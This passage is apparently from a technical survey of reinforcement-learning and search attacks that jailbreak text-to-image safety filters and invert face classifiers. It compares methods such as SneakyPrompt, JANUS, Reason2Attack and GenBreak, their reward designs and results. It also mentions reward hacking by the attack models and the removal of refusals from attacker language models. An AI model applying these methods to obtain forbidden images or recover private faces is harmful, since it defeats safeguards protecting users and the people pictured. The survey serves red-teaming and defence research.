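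Learning probably explains only a small part of SneakyPrompt's advantage over the older text attacks when prompts are re-used. Most of it seems to come from checking whether the returned image resembles the request. Brute force makes this check without learning, and its prompts worked again 61% of the time, compared with 69% for SneakyPrompt and 29% for TextFooler. Its image quality was about halfway between SneakyPrompt's and TextFooler's.

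The best evidence for learning is that SneakyPrompt needed a third as many queries as TextFooler and less than 1% as many as brute force. But learning seems unlikely to explain the whole gap with brute force. An untrained network's first attempts should succeed about as often as random ones, and the network gets only about nine updates before the search ends.

SneakyPrompt also stops a search early under certain conditions, such as when the reward stops changing, and returns the best prompt so far. Yang and colleagues credit both early stopping and reinforcement learning for the low query count, and their comparison doesn't separate the two. The preprint describes a brute-force search that tries every candidate and returns the best, while the published version describes one that stops at the first good match, yet both report 1,094 queries. A cleaner control would use random choice with the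 same stopping rules and 60-query limit.

In another test, Yang and colleagues did most of the training without querying the target generator. They trained the policy on the similarity between two texts, which a local text encoder can compute, and sent a prompt to the generator only when that similarity was high enough. This took 2.18 queries on average, and 96.42% of prompts passed, but the FID score rose from 108 to 149 and success on re-use fell to 55%. The method saves queries but produces worse pictures, because text similarity doesn't measure what the generator will draw.

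The attacker doesn't need the generator's own text encoder. The main results came from a different encoder, and switching to the generator's own left the number of queries almost unchanged at 9.60, though it improved the FID score to 97.

### JANUS and a policy with one number

JANUS, from 2026, has a far smaller policy. Zheng and colleagues fit its two distributions, $N_t$ around the forbidden request and $N_c$ around the cleaned version, to text alone, before using any feedback from the target. The attack then learns only $\alpha$, the share of prompts drawn from $N_t$. The policy gradient depends on

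$$\nabla_\alpha \log p_\alpha(p) = \frac{N_t(p) - N_c(p)}{\alpha N_t(p) + (1-\alpha) N_c(p)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a prompt has probability 0.03 under $N_t$ and 0.01 under $N_c$. The formula gives $0.02/0.02 = 1$, so a good reward for this prompt raises $\alpha$. If the two probabilities are swapped, the formula gives −1, and the same reward lowers $\alpha$. A prompt equally likely under both distributions does not change $\alpha$. Training $\alpha$ can therefore show only which of the two distributions yields better rewards.

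The main test ran 200 human-written requests against Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which was protected by a text filter and an image filter. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of eight images passed the filters and a separate detector found forbidden content in it. JANUS succeeded 43.15% of the time, compared with 25.30% for the best rival, QFA, and 11.24% for SneakyPrompt. On SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model, JANUS reached 58.20% and QFA 24.26%.

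JANUS's lead over QFA is much smaller with one image per prompt, at 12.40% to 9.85%. If every prompt had the same 12.4% chance with each image, at least one of eight images would succeed 65% of the time. The actual rate was 43%, which suggests that some prompts worked often and many never did.

QFA's figures are also inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues define the overall rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter, multiplied by the share of those that then succeed at the image stage. This gives 44.0% for JANUS, close to the reported rate, but 10.6% for QFA, less than half the 25.30% in the same table. If the stage figures are right, JANUS's lead is larger than reported, but the mismatch makes any exact margin unreliable.

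The team then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Passed text filter | Then succeeded at image stage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | 97.00% | 28.00% | 26.87% |
| Fixed reward instead of a harm score | 91.50% | 35.15% | 32.33% |
| Full JANUS | 94.25% | 46.65% | 44.50% |

With a single distribution, slightly more prompts passed the text filter, but far fewer led to a forbidden image that got through. This variant changes two things at once, because using one distribution also removes the need to learn a share. The second row is easier to interpret. Replacing the detector's score with a fixed reward lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, so a graded score for the image seems to help the search.

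Zheng and colleagues also tested fixed values of $\alpha$ in place of the learned one. With low values, prompts often passed the filters but produced tamer images. With a value of 1, the text filter blocked many more prompts. They report that the learned version did better overall than any fixed value they tried.

A trained $\alpha$ is also a single number, and on any one request no mixture can succeed more often than the better of its two distributions. Learning can still help across many requests when the better distribution differs between them. For example, suppose half the requests succeed 40% of the time with $N_t$ and never with $N_c$, and the other half do the reverse. Any fixed $\alpha$ then succeeds 20% of the time on average, while choosing the better distribution for each request succeeds 40% of the time.

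JANUS probably outperforms fixed values for this reason, or because it keeps the best prompts found during training. An attacker might do as well by drawing a few prompts from each distribution and continuing with the distribution that worked better. Comparing JANUS with that rule would show whether it needs a policy gradient.

The paper measures efficiency by running time, which can't be compared with SneakyPrompt's query counts. It lists about 88 seconds per successful prompt for JANUS and 82 for SneakyPrompt. It also lists 1,098 seconds per success for a rival method, MMP, which had no successes on that model, so the "per success" label can't be accurate for every method.

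### Choices without states

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, reduce one part of their attack to a bandit problem over a fixed list of options. A choice never changes the situation the learner faces next, so the problem has no states. The learner keeps an estimate $Q_k$ of the usual reward for each option $k$, divides the estimates by a constant $\tau$, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. A larger $\tau$ makes it try weaker options more often. After a reward $r$, it updates only the option it picked:

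$$Q_k \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,Q_k + \beta r$$

If an option's estimate is 0.4, its reward is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.52.

SneakyPrompt and JANUS are also close to bandits. Each attempt is a complete prompt, the reward arrives immediately, and the filter doesn't change between attempts. The three methods differ mainly in how they represent the choices. A learner that chooses from a short list needs few trials, but it can only find what is on the list. SneakyPrompt's network can produce trillions of replacements, but a typical search tries fewer than 25.

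Chen and colleagues compared the adaptive choice with one preset option on three image filters. With the adaptive choice, the share of images that passed rose from 46.0% to 56.0% on the first filter, from 51.5% to 59.0% on the second and from 40.5% to 47.0% on the third. As described, the adaptive method generates an image for each of several promising options before choosing one, so some of this gain may come from extra tries. A better baseline would choose at random from the same list and generate the same number of images.

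### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search also uses scores to improve its prompts, but it has no policy. It keeps a population of prompts, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the better ones. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a simple version. The program starts with prompts made of random words, swaps words between pairs of prompts, changes some words at random, and then randomly selects which prompts to keep, favouring those with high scores.

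A policy-gradient method stores what it learns as probabilities, while an evolutionary search stores it in the surviving prompts. Both need only scores, so they work with black-box access. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, recommends evolutionary search for such attacks partly because it can handle constraints on meaning and on how well a prompt transfers to other models. A reinforcement-learning reward can include the same constraints, so in principle neither approach has a clear advantage.

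*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) compares its own evolutionary search with SneakyPrompt on open models. The evolutionary search never queries the target and scores prompts with two surrogate filters and a text encoder. SneakyPrompt is designed to learn from the target's responses. Li, Wang and Wang tested 150 requests on six systems, each pairing one of two text filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. With four images per prompt, the evolutionary search succeeded 29.2% of the time on average, according to one image detector. SneakyPrompt averaged about 11% across the same systems.

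This doesn't show that evolution is better than reinforcement learning, because the evolutionary search also learned from the surrogate filters and started from changes that the team had screened in advance. Without the screening, its average fell to 25.7%. PGJ, which rewrites sensitive words without any search, averaged about 21% and also beat SneakyPrompt. The choice of candidate prompts may therefore matter more than the search method. A fair comparison of the two methods would need the same candidates, scores and number of trials for both.

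Li and colleagues also found that an attack can often pass the filter yet rarely produce a forbidden image. DACA, another rewriting attack, got 59.33% of its prompts past ShieldGemma, a filter based on a language model. It produced a forbidden image for at most 17.33% of requests, because the rewriting often removed the content that the attacker wanted. The measured success rate also depends on the detector. For SneakyPrompt on one of the six systems, the rate was 7.33% with one detector and 13.33% with the other.

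### Known filters and hidden ones

SneakyPrompt's own results look very different from those other teams obtained with it. The table shows the share of its prompts that passed various text filters.

| Test | Filter | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Keyword list | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | Keyword list | 97.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Classifier trained on Reddit posts | 78.84% |
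| Chen and colleagues | Classifier of the same description | 14.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Another text classifier | 34.00% |
| Li and colleagues | Apparently the same one as Zheng and colleagues | 33.33% |
| Li and colleagues | ShieldGemma, a language model | 32.67% |
| Chen and colleagues | ShieldLM, a language model | 8.9% |

The rate fell from 78.84% to 14.5% even though both teams used the same 200 requests. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier wrongly flags 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, and their own attack got only 31.0% of its prompts past the classifier. These results make a low rate plausible but don't explain why the original test found such a high one. The gap may be partly because the two teams used different image generators, and because researchers often tune a rival's attack less carefully than their own.

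Testing against a known filter can also exaggerate an attack's strength, because the search may exploit quirks of that filter. Li and colleagues saw this when they gave their search only one surrogate. Prompts developed against a classifier worked well on the other classifier but failed on the language-model filter, and prompts developed against a language model did the reverse. Using both surrogates performed slightly worse on each filter than the best single surrogate, but it avoided these failures, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which type of filter is in place.

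A commercial service may suspend an account, charge for queries or change its filters halfway through the search, none of which happens when researchers run a filter on their own computer. It may also check the request, the prompt and the finished picture in turn, whereas Yang and colleagues attacked the main filters in their study one at a time. Tests on open models can show that a particular filter has a weakness and how quickly a program finds it, but not how often an attack would succeed against a service whose filters are hidden. JANUS, for example, succeeded 43.15% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo but only 3.39% of the time on DALL·E 3.

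## Experiments that train a language model to write the prompts

SneakyPrompt and JANUS start a new search for every picture. The experiments in this section instead train one policy on many requests. The policy is a language model that rewrites each forbidden request it receives.

### Examples first, then rewards

The training usually has two stages. *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used both stages to train a version of Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, whose built-in ethical limits had already been removed.

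The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model sees a forbidden request $x$ and an example text $y$, which reasons about the request and ends in a prompt that worked. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the example, by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Zhang and colleagues used 400 such examples. The model learns what a rewrite looks like, but it gets no feedback on its own attempts.

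In the second stage, the model writes its own prompts, a program sends them to the image generator, and the results determine the reward. A policy gradient updates the model, as it does SneakyPrompt's much smaller network. The team used 2,490 forbidden requests in this stage and kept another 400 for testing.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Reason2Attack uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the usual reward, which serves as the baseline. GRPO saves the cost of that network by taking the baseline from a group of attempts. For each request, the model writes $G$ prompts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of prompt $i$ is

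$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Flow-GRPO applies the same weighting to images. If four attempts to get a cat past a filter earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, each failure has an advantage of about −0.58 and the success has an advantage of about 1.73.

If all four attempts earn 0, or all four succeed, every numerator is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so the advantages are 0 and the attempts give no signal.

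The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with others for the same request. The overall size of the rewards therefore doesn't affect it. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 give the same advantages as before, −0.58 for each 0 and 1.73 for the 0.01. This helps if the 0.01 reflects real progress, but if it is noise in the scoring program, the model learns from it just as strongly.

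GRPO also limits how far the model can move. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of prompt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where clip keeps $\rho_i$ within the stated range. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a successful prompt's probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%, raising it further in the same round adds nothing to the first term. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

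### When every attempt fails

A reward is sparse when few attempts earn anything. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* measures how quickly rewards become sparse as filters are added. The team generated 10,000 random rewordings of forbidden requests and counted those that passed every filter and still led to a matching image. The last column below converts the paper's figures into the share of groups of eight attempts that would contain no success, assuming every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

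| Filters | Successful rewordings | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.3% | 35% |
| Text and image | 2.7% | 80% |
| Text, image and a combined check | 0.4% | 97% |

A model that starts from random rewording would therefore learn almost nothing against three filters if only complete success earned a reward.

Zhang and colleagues give partial credit instead. Their reward has the form

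$$r = R_{\text{reasoning}} \times \big(\gamma_1 R_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 R_{\text{pass}} + R_{\text{image}}\big)$$

The model earns credit for a prompt short enough for the generator to process in full, for getting past the filters, and for an image that matches the request. It earns nothing if it skips the reasoning. Suppose the model makes four attempts to get an image of a cat. The filter blocks three, and the fourth passes but produces an empty chair. If only complete success earned a reward, all four would score zero. With partial credit, the fourth scores higher than the others, so the model still learns how to get past the filter.

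The image part of the reward equals the similarity score below a threshold of 0.26 and jumps to 1 above it, so an image that just misses the threshold earns about a quarter as much as one that just passes. The formula compares the image with the rewritten prompt, but the accompanying text and the formal goal refer to the original request. This is probably an error in notation. Taken literally, the formula would let the model earn the full image reward by asking for an empty chair and getting one, whatever the original request was.

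### What each stage of Reason2Attack added

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by one text filter and one image filter. The language model could try up to six prompts per request, and Stable Diffusion made four images for each prompt. An attack succeeded if at least one image got past the filters and a vision-language model judged it to be forbidden content.

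| Training | Success rate | Requests out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 195 |
| Examples only | 0.74 | 296 |
| Reward for final success only | 0.74 | 296 |
| Reward with partial credit | 0.87 | 347 |
| Examples, then reward with partial credit | 0.90 | 361 |

Zhang and colleagues label the last row as examples followed by a reward for final success. This looks like a mistake, because elsewhere they define the full method as examples followed by partial credit, and the row's success rates match those of the full method in the main results.

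If so, the ablation doesn't include a model trained on examples and then rewarded for final success. This gap matters because training on examples also makes rewards less sparse. The untrained model succeeded on 49% of requests within six tries. If all requests were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 11% per try, and 41% of groups of eight tries would contain no success. After training on examples, the same calculation gives 20% per try and 17% of groups without a success. Requests vary in difficulty, so the true shares of groups without a success are higher, but partial credit probably matters less for a model that has already seen examples.

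The results fit this explanation. Adding examples to partial credit gained only 14 requests out of 400, which could be chance. Partial credit without examples gained 51 requests over the reward for final success, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test requests. Its advantage was also largest for sexual content, where the untrained model did worst. Partial credit raised the success rate there from 0.35 to 0.76, while the reward for final success raised it to 0.58. In the other three categories, the gap between the two rewards was 10 to 12 points.

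The full method also outperformed CMMA, which prompts a language model without training it. CMMA succeeded on 69% of requests and averaged 21.7 queries, while Reason2Attack averaged 2.5, not counting training. One pass over the 2,490 training requests, with eight attempts at each, takes 19,920 prompts. Reason2Attack saves about 19 queries per request, so an attacker would make up for the training prompts after roughly 1,000 requests. However, the attacker can send the training prompts to a surrogate model, where no provider can notice them.

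### Why plain reinforcement learning repeats itself

Maximising expected reward does not require a policy to vary its prompts. If one prompt for a cat earns 0.9 and all others earn less, the best policy is to write that prompt every time. This may suit an attacker who wants one picture, but it is little use to a developer looking for weaknesses, who would block that prompt and learn nothing about the other prompts.

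*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this problem in attacks on language models. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model isn't a good cure, because the original may be bad at finding weaknesses. The proposed solution is to add two terms to the reward:

$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ gives a larger reward to prompts that are less likely under the policy. Each $B_i$ is a bonus for novelty, such as wording or meaning unlike that of earlier prompts. If the prompt with a reward of 0.9 no longer earns any novelty bonus, a new prompt with a reward of 0.7 and a novelty bonus of 0.3 has a higher total.

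Wang and colleagues built on this in GenBreak, which trains a language model with 1 billion parameters on examples and then with GRPO. Let $s$ be the harm score of the image, let $C$ be 1 if the attempt passes every filter, and let $B$ be 1 if the prompt contains no word from a blacklist. Apart from some terms that discourage gibberish, the reward simplifies to

$$R = s\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 B) + \text{bonuses for variety}$$

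The first part of the reward is zero for a harmless image, even if the image easily passes the filter. A forbidden image that the filter blocks still receives $\lambda_1 s$, so the reward is far less sparse than one given only for complete success. But this reward works only if the attacker can see blocked images.

The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1, protected by two text filters and an image filter. The success rate is the share of prompts that passed the filters and produced an image with a harm score above 0.5. Higher variety scores mean less repetition.

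| Method | Success | Average harm score | Variety of wording | Variety of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.842 | 0.073 | 0.338 |
| Curiosity-driven | 2.9% | 0.757 | 0.863 | 0.418 |
| GenBreak | 60.8% | 0.805 | 0.713 | 0.370 |

Plain reinforcement learning collapsed to near-identical prompts, and the novelty rewards prevented this. However, GenBreak's images were hardly more varied than the collapsed model's, perhaps partly because pictures of the same forbidden subject tend to look alike. A developer who wants varied images to train an image filter therefore gets less variety than the wording of the prompts suggests.

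### Baselines built for other aims

The gap between 60.8% and 0.7% doesn't show that GenBreak learns better, because Wang and colleagues rewarded GenBreak for exactly what the test measured, while neither the plain nor the curiosity-driven model received a reward for passing filters. The original curiosity-driven training also used GPT-2, an older and weaker language model, and GenBreak had a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

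The comparison therefore partly reflects a difference in the methods' goals. A fairer baseline would start from the same fine-tuned model and receive the reward $C \cdot s$, with no bonuses. Wang and colleagues do remove individual rewards from GenBreak, and they report that it struggles to get past the filters without the reward for passing them, which supports the simplest explanation of the gap, that the methods were trained for different goals.

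Wang and colleagues also tested GenBreak's model on the same seed prompts it had rewritten in training, and against the same filters. Reason2Attack's 400 test requests were new to its model, so its 90% success rate is better evidence that a trained model can handle requests it hasn't seen.

### When the attacker's reward goes wrong

Reward hacking affects attackers as well as developers. After long training, GenBreak's model began to scatter punctuation through its prompts, which raised their variety score without making them usefully different. Wang and colleagues already penalised gibberish, but their detector missed the extra punctuation, so they added a rule against it.

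A similar problem can affect the harm score. If a detector mistakes certain colours or textures for forbidden content, a language model trained on its scores will tend to write prompts that produce them. Wang and colleagues average the scores of two or three detectors to make this harder. They use the same average to measure success, so any error the detectors share would raise both the reward and the reported result. Human judges could reveal such errors.

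### Systems that learn only part of the attack

Several recent systems divide the work among agents, here meaning language models with written instructions for particular roles. Much of the systems' skill comes from models that stay unchanged, although descriptions of the systems mention learning.

CRACK, the system in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, has one agent that rewrites the prompt, one that imitates a set of filters, and one that judges whether the rewrite is an improvement. All three use DeepSeek V3 without further training. The trained component is a small network that picks one of five rewriting strategies.

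Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *RunawayEvil*, attack models that generate video from an image and text. Their system also learns to choose a strategy, but a prompted language model adds new strategies to the list based on earlier successes. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, present ADVPIE, which searches for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images, without training any network.

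| | CRACK | RunawayEvil | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, and which imitation filters flag it | The input picture | All earlier prompts, images and scores |
| Action | Choose one of five strategies | Choose from a growing list of strategies | Write the next prompt |
| Reward or score | Bonus for passing, plus the judge's score | Bonus for an unsafe video, minus penalties for extra steps, suspicious words and visible edits | The image's harm score minus the prompt's, with weights |
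| What changes with experience | A small policy network | A policy network, the list and a memory of successes | A running average for each token |
| What is only prompted | Rewriting, imitating filters, judging | Inventing strategies, planning the text and edits | Writing and judging |

CRACK's ablation appears to show a large benefit from learning. With a fixed way of choosing strategies, the success rate fell by 24 to 31 percentage points across three filters and three sets of requests. Against the combined text-and-image filter, it fell from 83.01% to 54.65% on one set. The paper's text gives the drop as 10–20%, which doesn't match its tables.

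However, the fixed rule may have been a weak baseline. On two of the three filters, the rewriting agent alone, with no feedback to learn from, did better than the full system with the fixed rule. Choosing among the five strategies at random would be a more informative control.

CRACK's reported efficiency is also doubtful. It supposedly needs six queries, against 39.96 for SneakyPrompt. The six reportedly come from two agents each making one assessment in each of three rounds, so they seem to be calls to the attacker's own agents, not requests to the image generator.

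Wang, Qian and colleagues compared learned choices of strategy with random ones. Averaged over two video models and three judges, RunawayEvil succeeded 74.2% of the time with learned choices and 71.5% with random ones. On one of the two models, every judge gave the two versions identical scores. Letting the language model invent strategies raised the average to 87.2%, so most of the measured gain came from prompting it for new strategies. The team didn't test random choice from this longer list, and learning may matter more when there are more options.

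RunawayEvil's lead over older attacks depends heavily on the test. On ordinary captioned photographs, it averaged 87.6%, against 36.8% for PGJ, which replaces sensitive words without searching. On a safety benchmark, the figures were 92.7% and 83.7%. PGJ disguises forbidden requests, and an ordinary caption contains nothing to disguise, so the first comparison is probably weak evidence of which attack is stronger. All four video models were open, although the abstract calls them commercial.

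ADVPIE leaves its language model frozen and learns by keeping an average score for each token it has used, much like the estimates in a bandit problem. When it writes the next prompt, it makes tokens with good averages more likely and those with bad ones less likely. Every token in a prompt gets the same score, so "red" gets as much credit as "cat" for a picture of a cat, and their averages differ only after repeated use in different prompts. In a test on sexual content, removing this mechanism lowered the success rate from 37.67% to 24.50%.

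Ma, Han and colleagues also asked people to check the results, which matters because Gemma 3 both guided the attack and served as one of the automated judges. For each of four image models, three people assessed 220 of ADVPIE's prompts and the resulting images. The first two models in the table had received extra safety training.

| Image model | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
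| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.45% | 24.73% | 11.5% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.52% | 23.61% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 11.0% |

ADVPIE still beat its rivals when judged by human majority vote, but its success rates were much lower than those from the automated judges. Safety training roughly halved the success rate according to the automated judges, but had no such effect according to the human votes. People also had to agree that the prompt looked harmless, so errors about the images don't explain all of the drop. A rate from a single automated judge is a poor guide to how often an attack produces images people would consider harmful.

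### Whether training beats prompting

An attacker may not need to train a language model if prompting one accounts for so much of an attack's success. *RISE* (2026) tested this with a public version of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, modified to remove refusals. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor GRPO improved its results, though GRPO did help with a separate internal model. These tests used offline GRPO, which trains on a fixed set of earlier attempts, so the model never learned from the results of its own new prompts. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the usual form of GRPO.

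*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without policy gradients. It alternates between searching for good additions to a harmless prompt and fine-tuning the language model on the best ones. The paper tests this attack on image models with built-in safeguards, including some with erased concepts. Fine-tuning raised the success rate in all eight combinations of model and content. Against ESD, a concept-erasure method, the success rate for nudity rose from 25% to 61.5%. *ReLAPSe* (2026) also attacks models with erased concepts, but uses reinforcement learning.

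Even here, a trivial baseline that added one fixed phrase to every prompt, with no language model, succeeded 32% of the time against ESD. Against Receler, another erasure method, the fixed phrase succeeded 30.5% of the time and the full method 36.5%. Training clearly helped against some safeguards, but without such a baseline, researchers can credit training for exploiting a weakness that almost any attack would find.

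### Red-teaming and release

Researchers usually present these systems as red-teaming tools, which developers can use to attack their own models before someone else does. This is reasonable because a trained model can write thousands of test prompts with little compute, and Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning filters on the prompts it finds. Developers also have an advantage over outside attackers because they can see blocked images and know which filter stopped each attempt. How much red-teaming protects users depends on whether an improved filter also stops an attacker who retrains against it.

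The same tools can help people who want forbidden images, and Ma, Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make such images easier to get. An attacker who can't see the images a service blocks can still use a transfer attack, which means developing prompts on one model and then using them on another. GenBreak's team tried this on commercial services with some success.

Wang and colleagues plan to ask people for contact details and a reason before giving them GenBreak's data or models. Ma, Han and colleagues published ADVPIE's code but withheld the prompts and harmful images it produced. Wang, Qian and colleagues released RunawayEvil's code publicly.

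Publishing code without the prompts protects mainly against people who lack the skill or hardware to run it. A list of working prompts is easy to misuse, but it becomes less useful once providers block the prompts. Code can produce new prompts after every change to a filter, so it is more useful to both developers and capable attackers. A trained prompt-writing model may be the riskiest thing to release, because it needs no further search and may work on requests its makers never tried. Restricting access to the model, as Wang and colleagues propose, therefore makes more sense than withholding only the prompts, although anyone with enough computing power could train a similar model from a detailed description of the method.

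## Experiments that steer latent codes and intermediate steps

An attacker can also keep the prompt the same and change the latent code or the partly denoised image between steps. Researchers have built both attacks and harmless systems that learn this kind of control.

### A picture that decodes as another picture

The early attacks used gradients, not reinforcement learning. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a latent code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only the codes. An attacker shows the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten. The sender sees a kitten and sends the code, but the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request for money.

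The attacker starts with the kitten picture $x$ and the latent code $z_t$ of the picture that the receiver should see. The attack searches for an altered picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert x - x^* \rVert + \lVert z_t - f_{\text{enc}}(x^*) \rVert$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder. The first term keeps the altered picture close to the kitten, and the second moves its code towards the target's. Computing the gradient requires a copy of the model.

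The team tried to make photographs of other house-number digits decode as zeros, and about 85 of 100 rebuilt images were convincing zeros. A second method, which compared the rebuilt images instead of their codes, produced only about 5, although it worked as well as the first method on simpler handwritten digits.

A third method trained a classifier on the latent codes and searched for altered pictures that the classifier would label as the chosen digit. When the target was a handwritten 4, the classifier labelled every altered picture as a 4, but none of the reconstructed images passed as a 4. The search had exploited errors in the score without producing the intended image, much as in reward hacking.

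### An agent that chooses the latent code

By 2023, researchers were using reinforcement learning to choose a GAN's latent code. Abbasian, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Latent Space of GANs through Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add to it. Given a 5 and the task "+2", the agent had to make the GAN draw a 7. The state is a compressed version of the picture together with the task, and the action is the GAN's latent code, a list of five numbers between −1 and 1. The reward is

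$$R = 30\,p + d$$

where $p$ is a classifier's confidence that the drawing shows the right digit, and $d$ measures how realistic the drawing looks.

A latent code can take any value in a continuous range, so the agent can't keep a separate probability for each choice. It uses an actor-critic method instead. One network, the critic, learns from past attempts to predict the reward $Q(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$. Another, the actor, picks the action and shifts it in the direction that raises the critic's prediction:

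$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\big]$$

The gradient passes through the agent's own critic, so the GAN and the classifier can remain black boxes.

The agent produced the right digit in 95.31% of 10,000 tests, and in 81.79% with noise added to the input pictures. But the classifier that supplied the reward also judged the results, as in the GenBreak tests. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to control a small GAN, but not that reinforcement learning is necessary. The reward doesn't require the new digit to resemble the old one in style, so a program could solve the task with a digit classifier and a list of ten good latent codes.

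### Recovering faces from a classifier

Model inversion applies the same idea to an attack on privacy. A company trains a face classifier on private photographs, and an attacker targets the classifier to try to produce a recognisable picture of someone in those photographs. The attacker uses their own image generator, usually a GAN trained on public photographs of other people.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, introduced a method called RLB-MI. The attacker submits generated pictures to the classifier and sees its confidence in each possible identity. Each episode begins with a random latent code $s_0$. The agent's action $a_t$ is another latent code, and the state moves towards it:

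$$s_{t+1} = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t$$

Write $G$ for the generator and $T_y$ for the classifier's confidence in the target identity $y$. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r_1 = \log T_y(G(s_{t+1})), \qquad r_2 = \log T_y(G(a_t))$$

$$r_3 = \log \max\big\{\epsilon,\; T_y(G(s_{t+1})) - \max_{i \ne y} T_i(G(s_{t+1}))\big\}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the last logarithm defined. Suppose the classifier recognises individual cats, and generated pictures A and B each get a confidence of 0.5 for the target cat. Picture A also gets 0.4 for another cat, while picture B gets at most 0.1 for any other. The first term is −0.69 for both, but the third is −2.3 for A and −0.9 for B. The agent therefore learns to produce features that distinguish the target.

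In the main experiments, each episode lasts one step and $\alpha$ is 0. The new state then equals the action, so the random starting code has no effect on the reward. This makes the task a bandit problem with continuous actions, although the paper presents it as a path through latent space. Raising $\alpha$ produced more varied faces, but fewer passed as the target.

Han, Choi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the private photographs and counted an attack as successful if that classifier recognised the target in the generated face. Success means that the face has the target's recognisable features, not that it copies a private photograph. The table gives success rates against one type of face classifier, trained on each of three datasets. The generator learned either from other people in the same dataset or from FFHQ, a separate collection of faces.

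| Private faces | Generator trained on | RLB-MI | MIRROR | BREP-MI | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Same dataset | 79.3% | 53.0% | 72.1% | 74.1% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.3% | 26.6% | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| FaceScrub | Same dataset | 47.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 38.5% | 25.0% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| PubFig83 | Same dataset | 42.0% | 28.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 40.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 30.0% |

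MIRROR uses the same confidence scores as RLB-MI, but with an evolutionary search. BREP-MI uses only the classifier's final label, and KED-MI has full access to the classifier. RLB-MI did best in every row, but some of its leads are small. The PubFig83 classifier covers 50 people, so 42% against 40% is a difference of one person. On CelebA, most of RLB-MI's lead over BREP-MI disappeared when the generator was trained on FFHQ, a setup closer to what a real attacker would face.

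The attack trains a new agent for each person over 40,000 episodes, so it needs at least 40,000 queries per person. Attacking all 1,000 people in the CelebA classifier would take at least 40 million. The paper's results tables give no query counts for the rival methods, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning saves queries. On PubFig83, success peaked at 25,000 episodes and then fell with more training because the agent began to exploit quirks of the classifier under attack. An attacker without a second classifier wouldn't know when to stop training.

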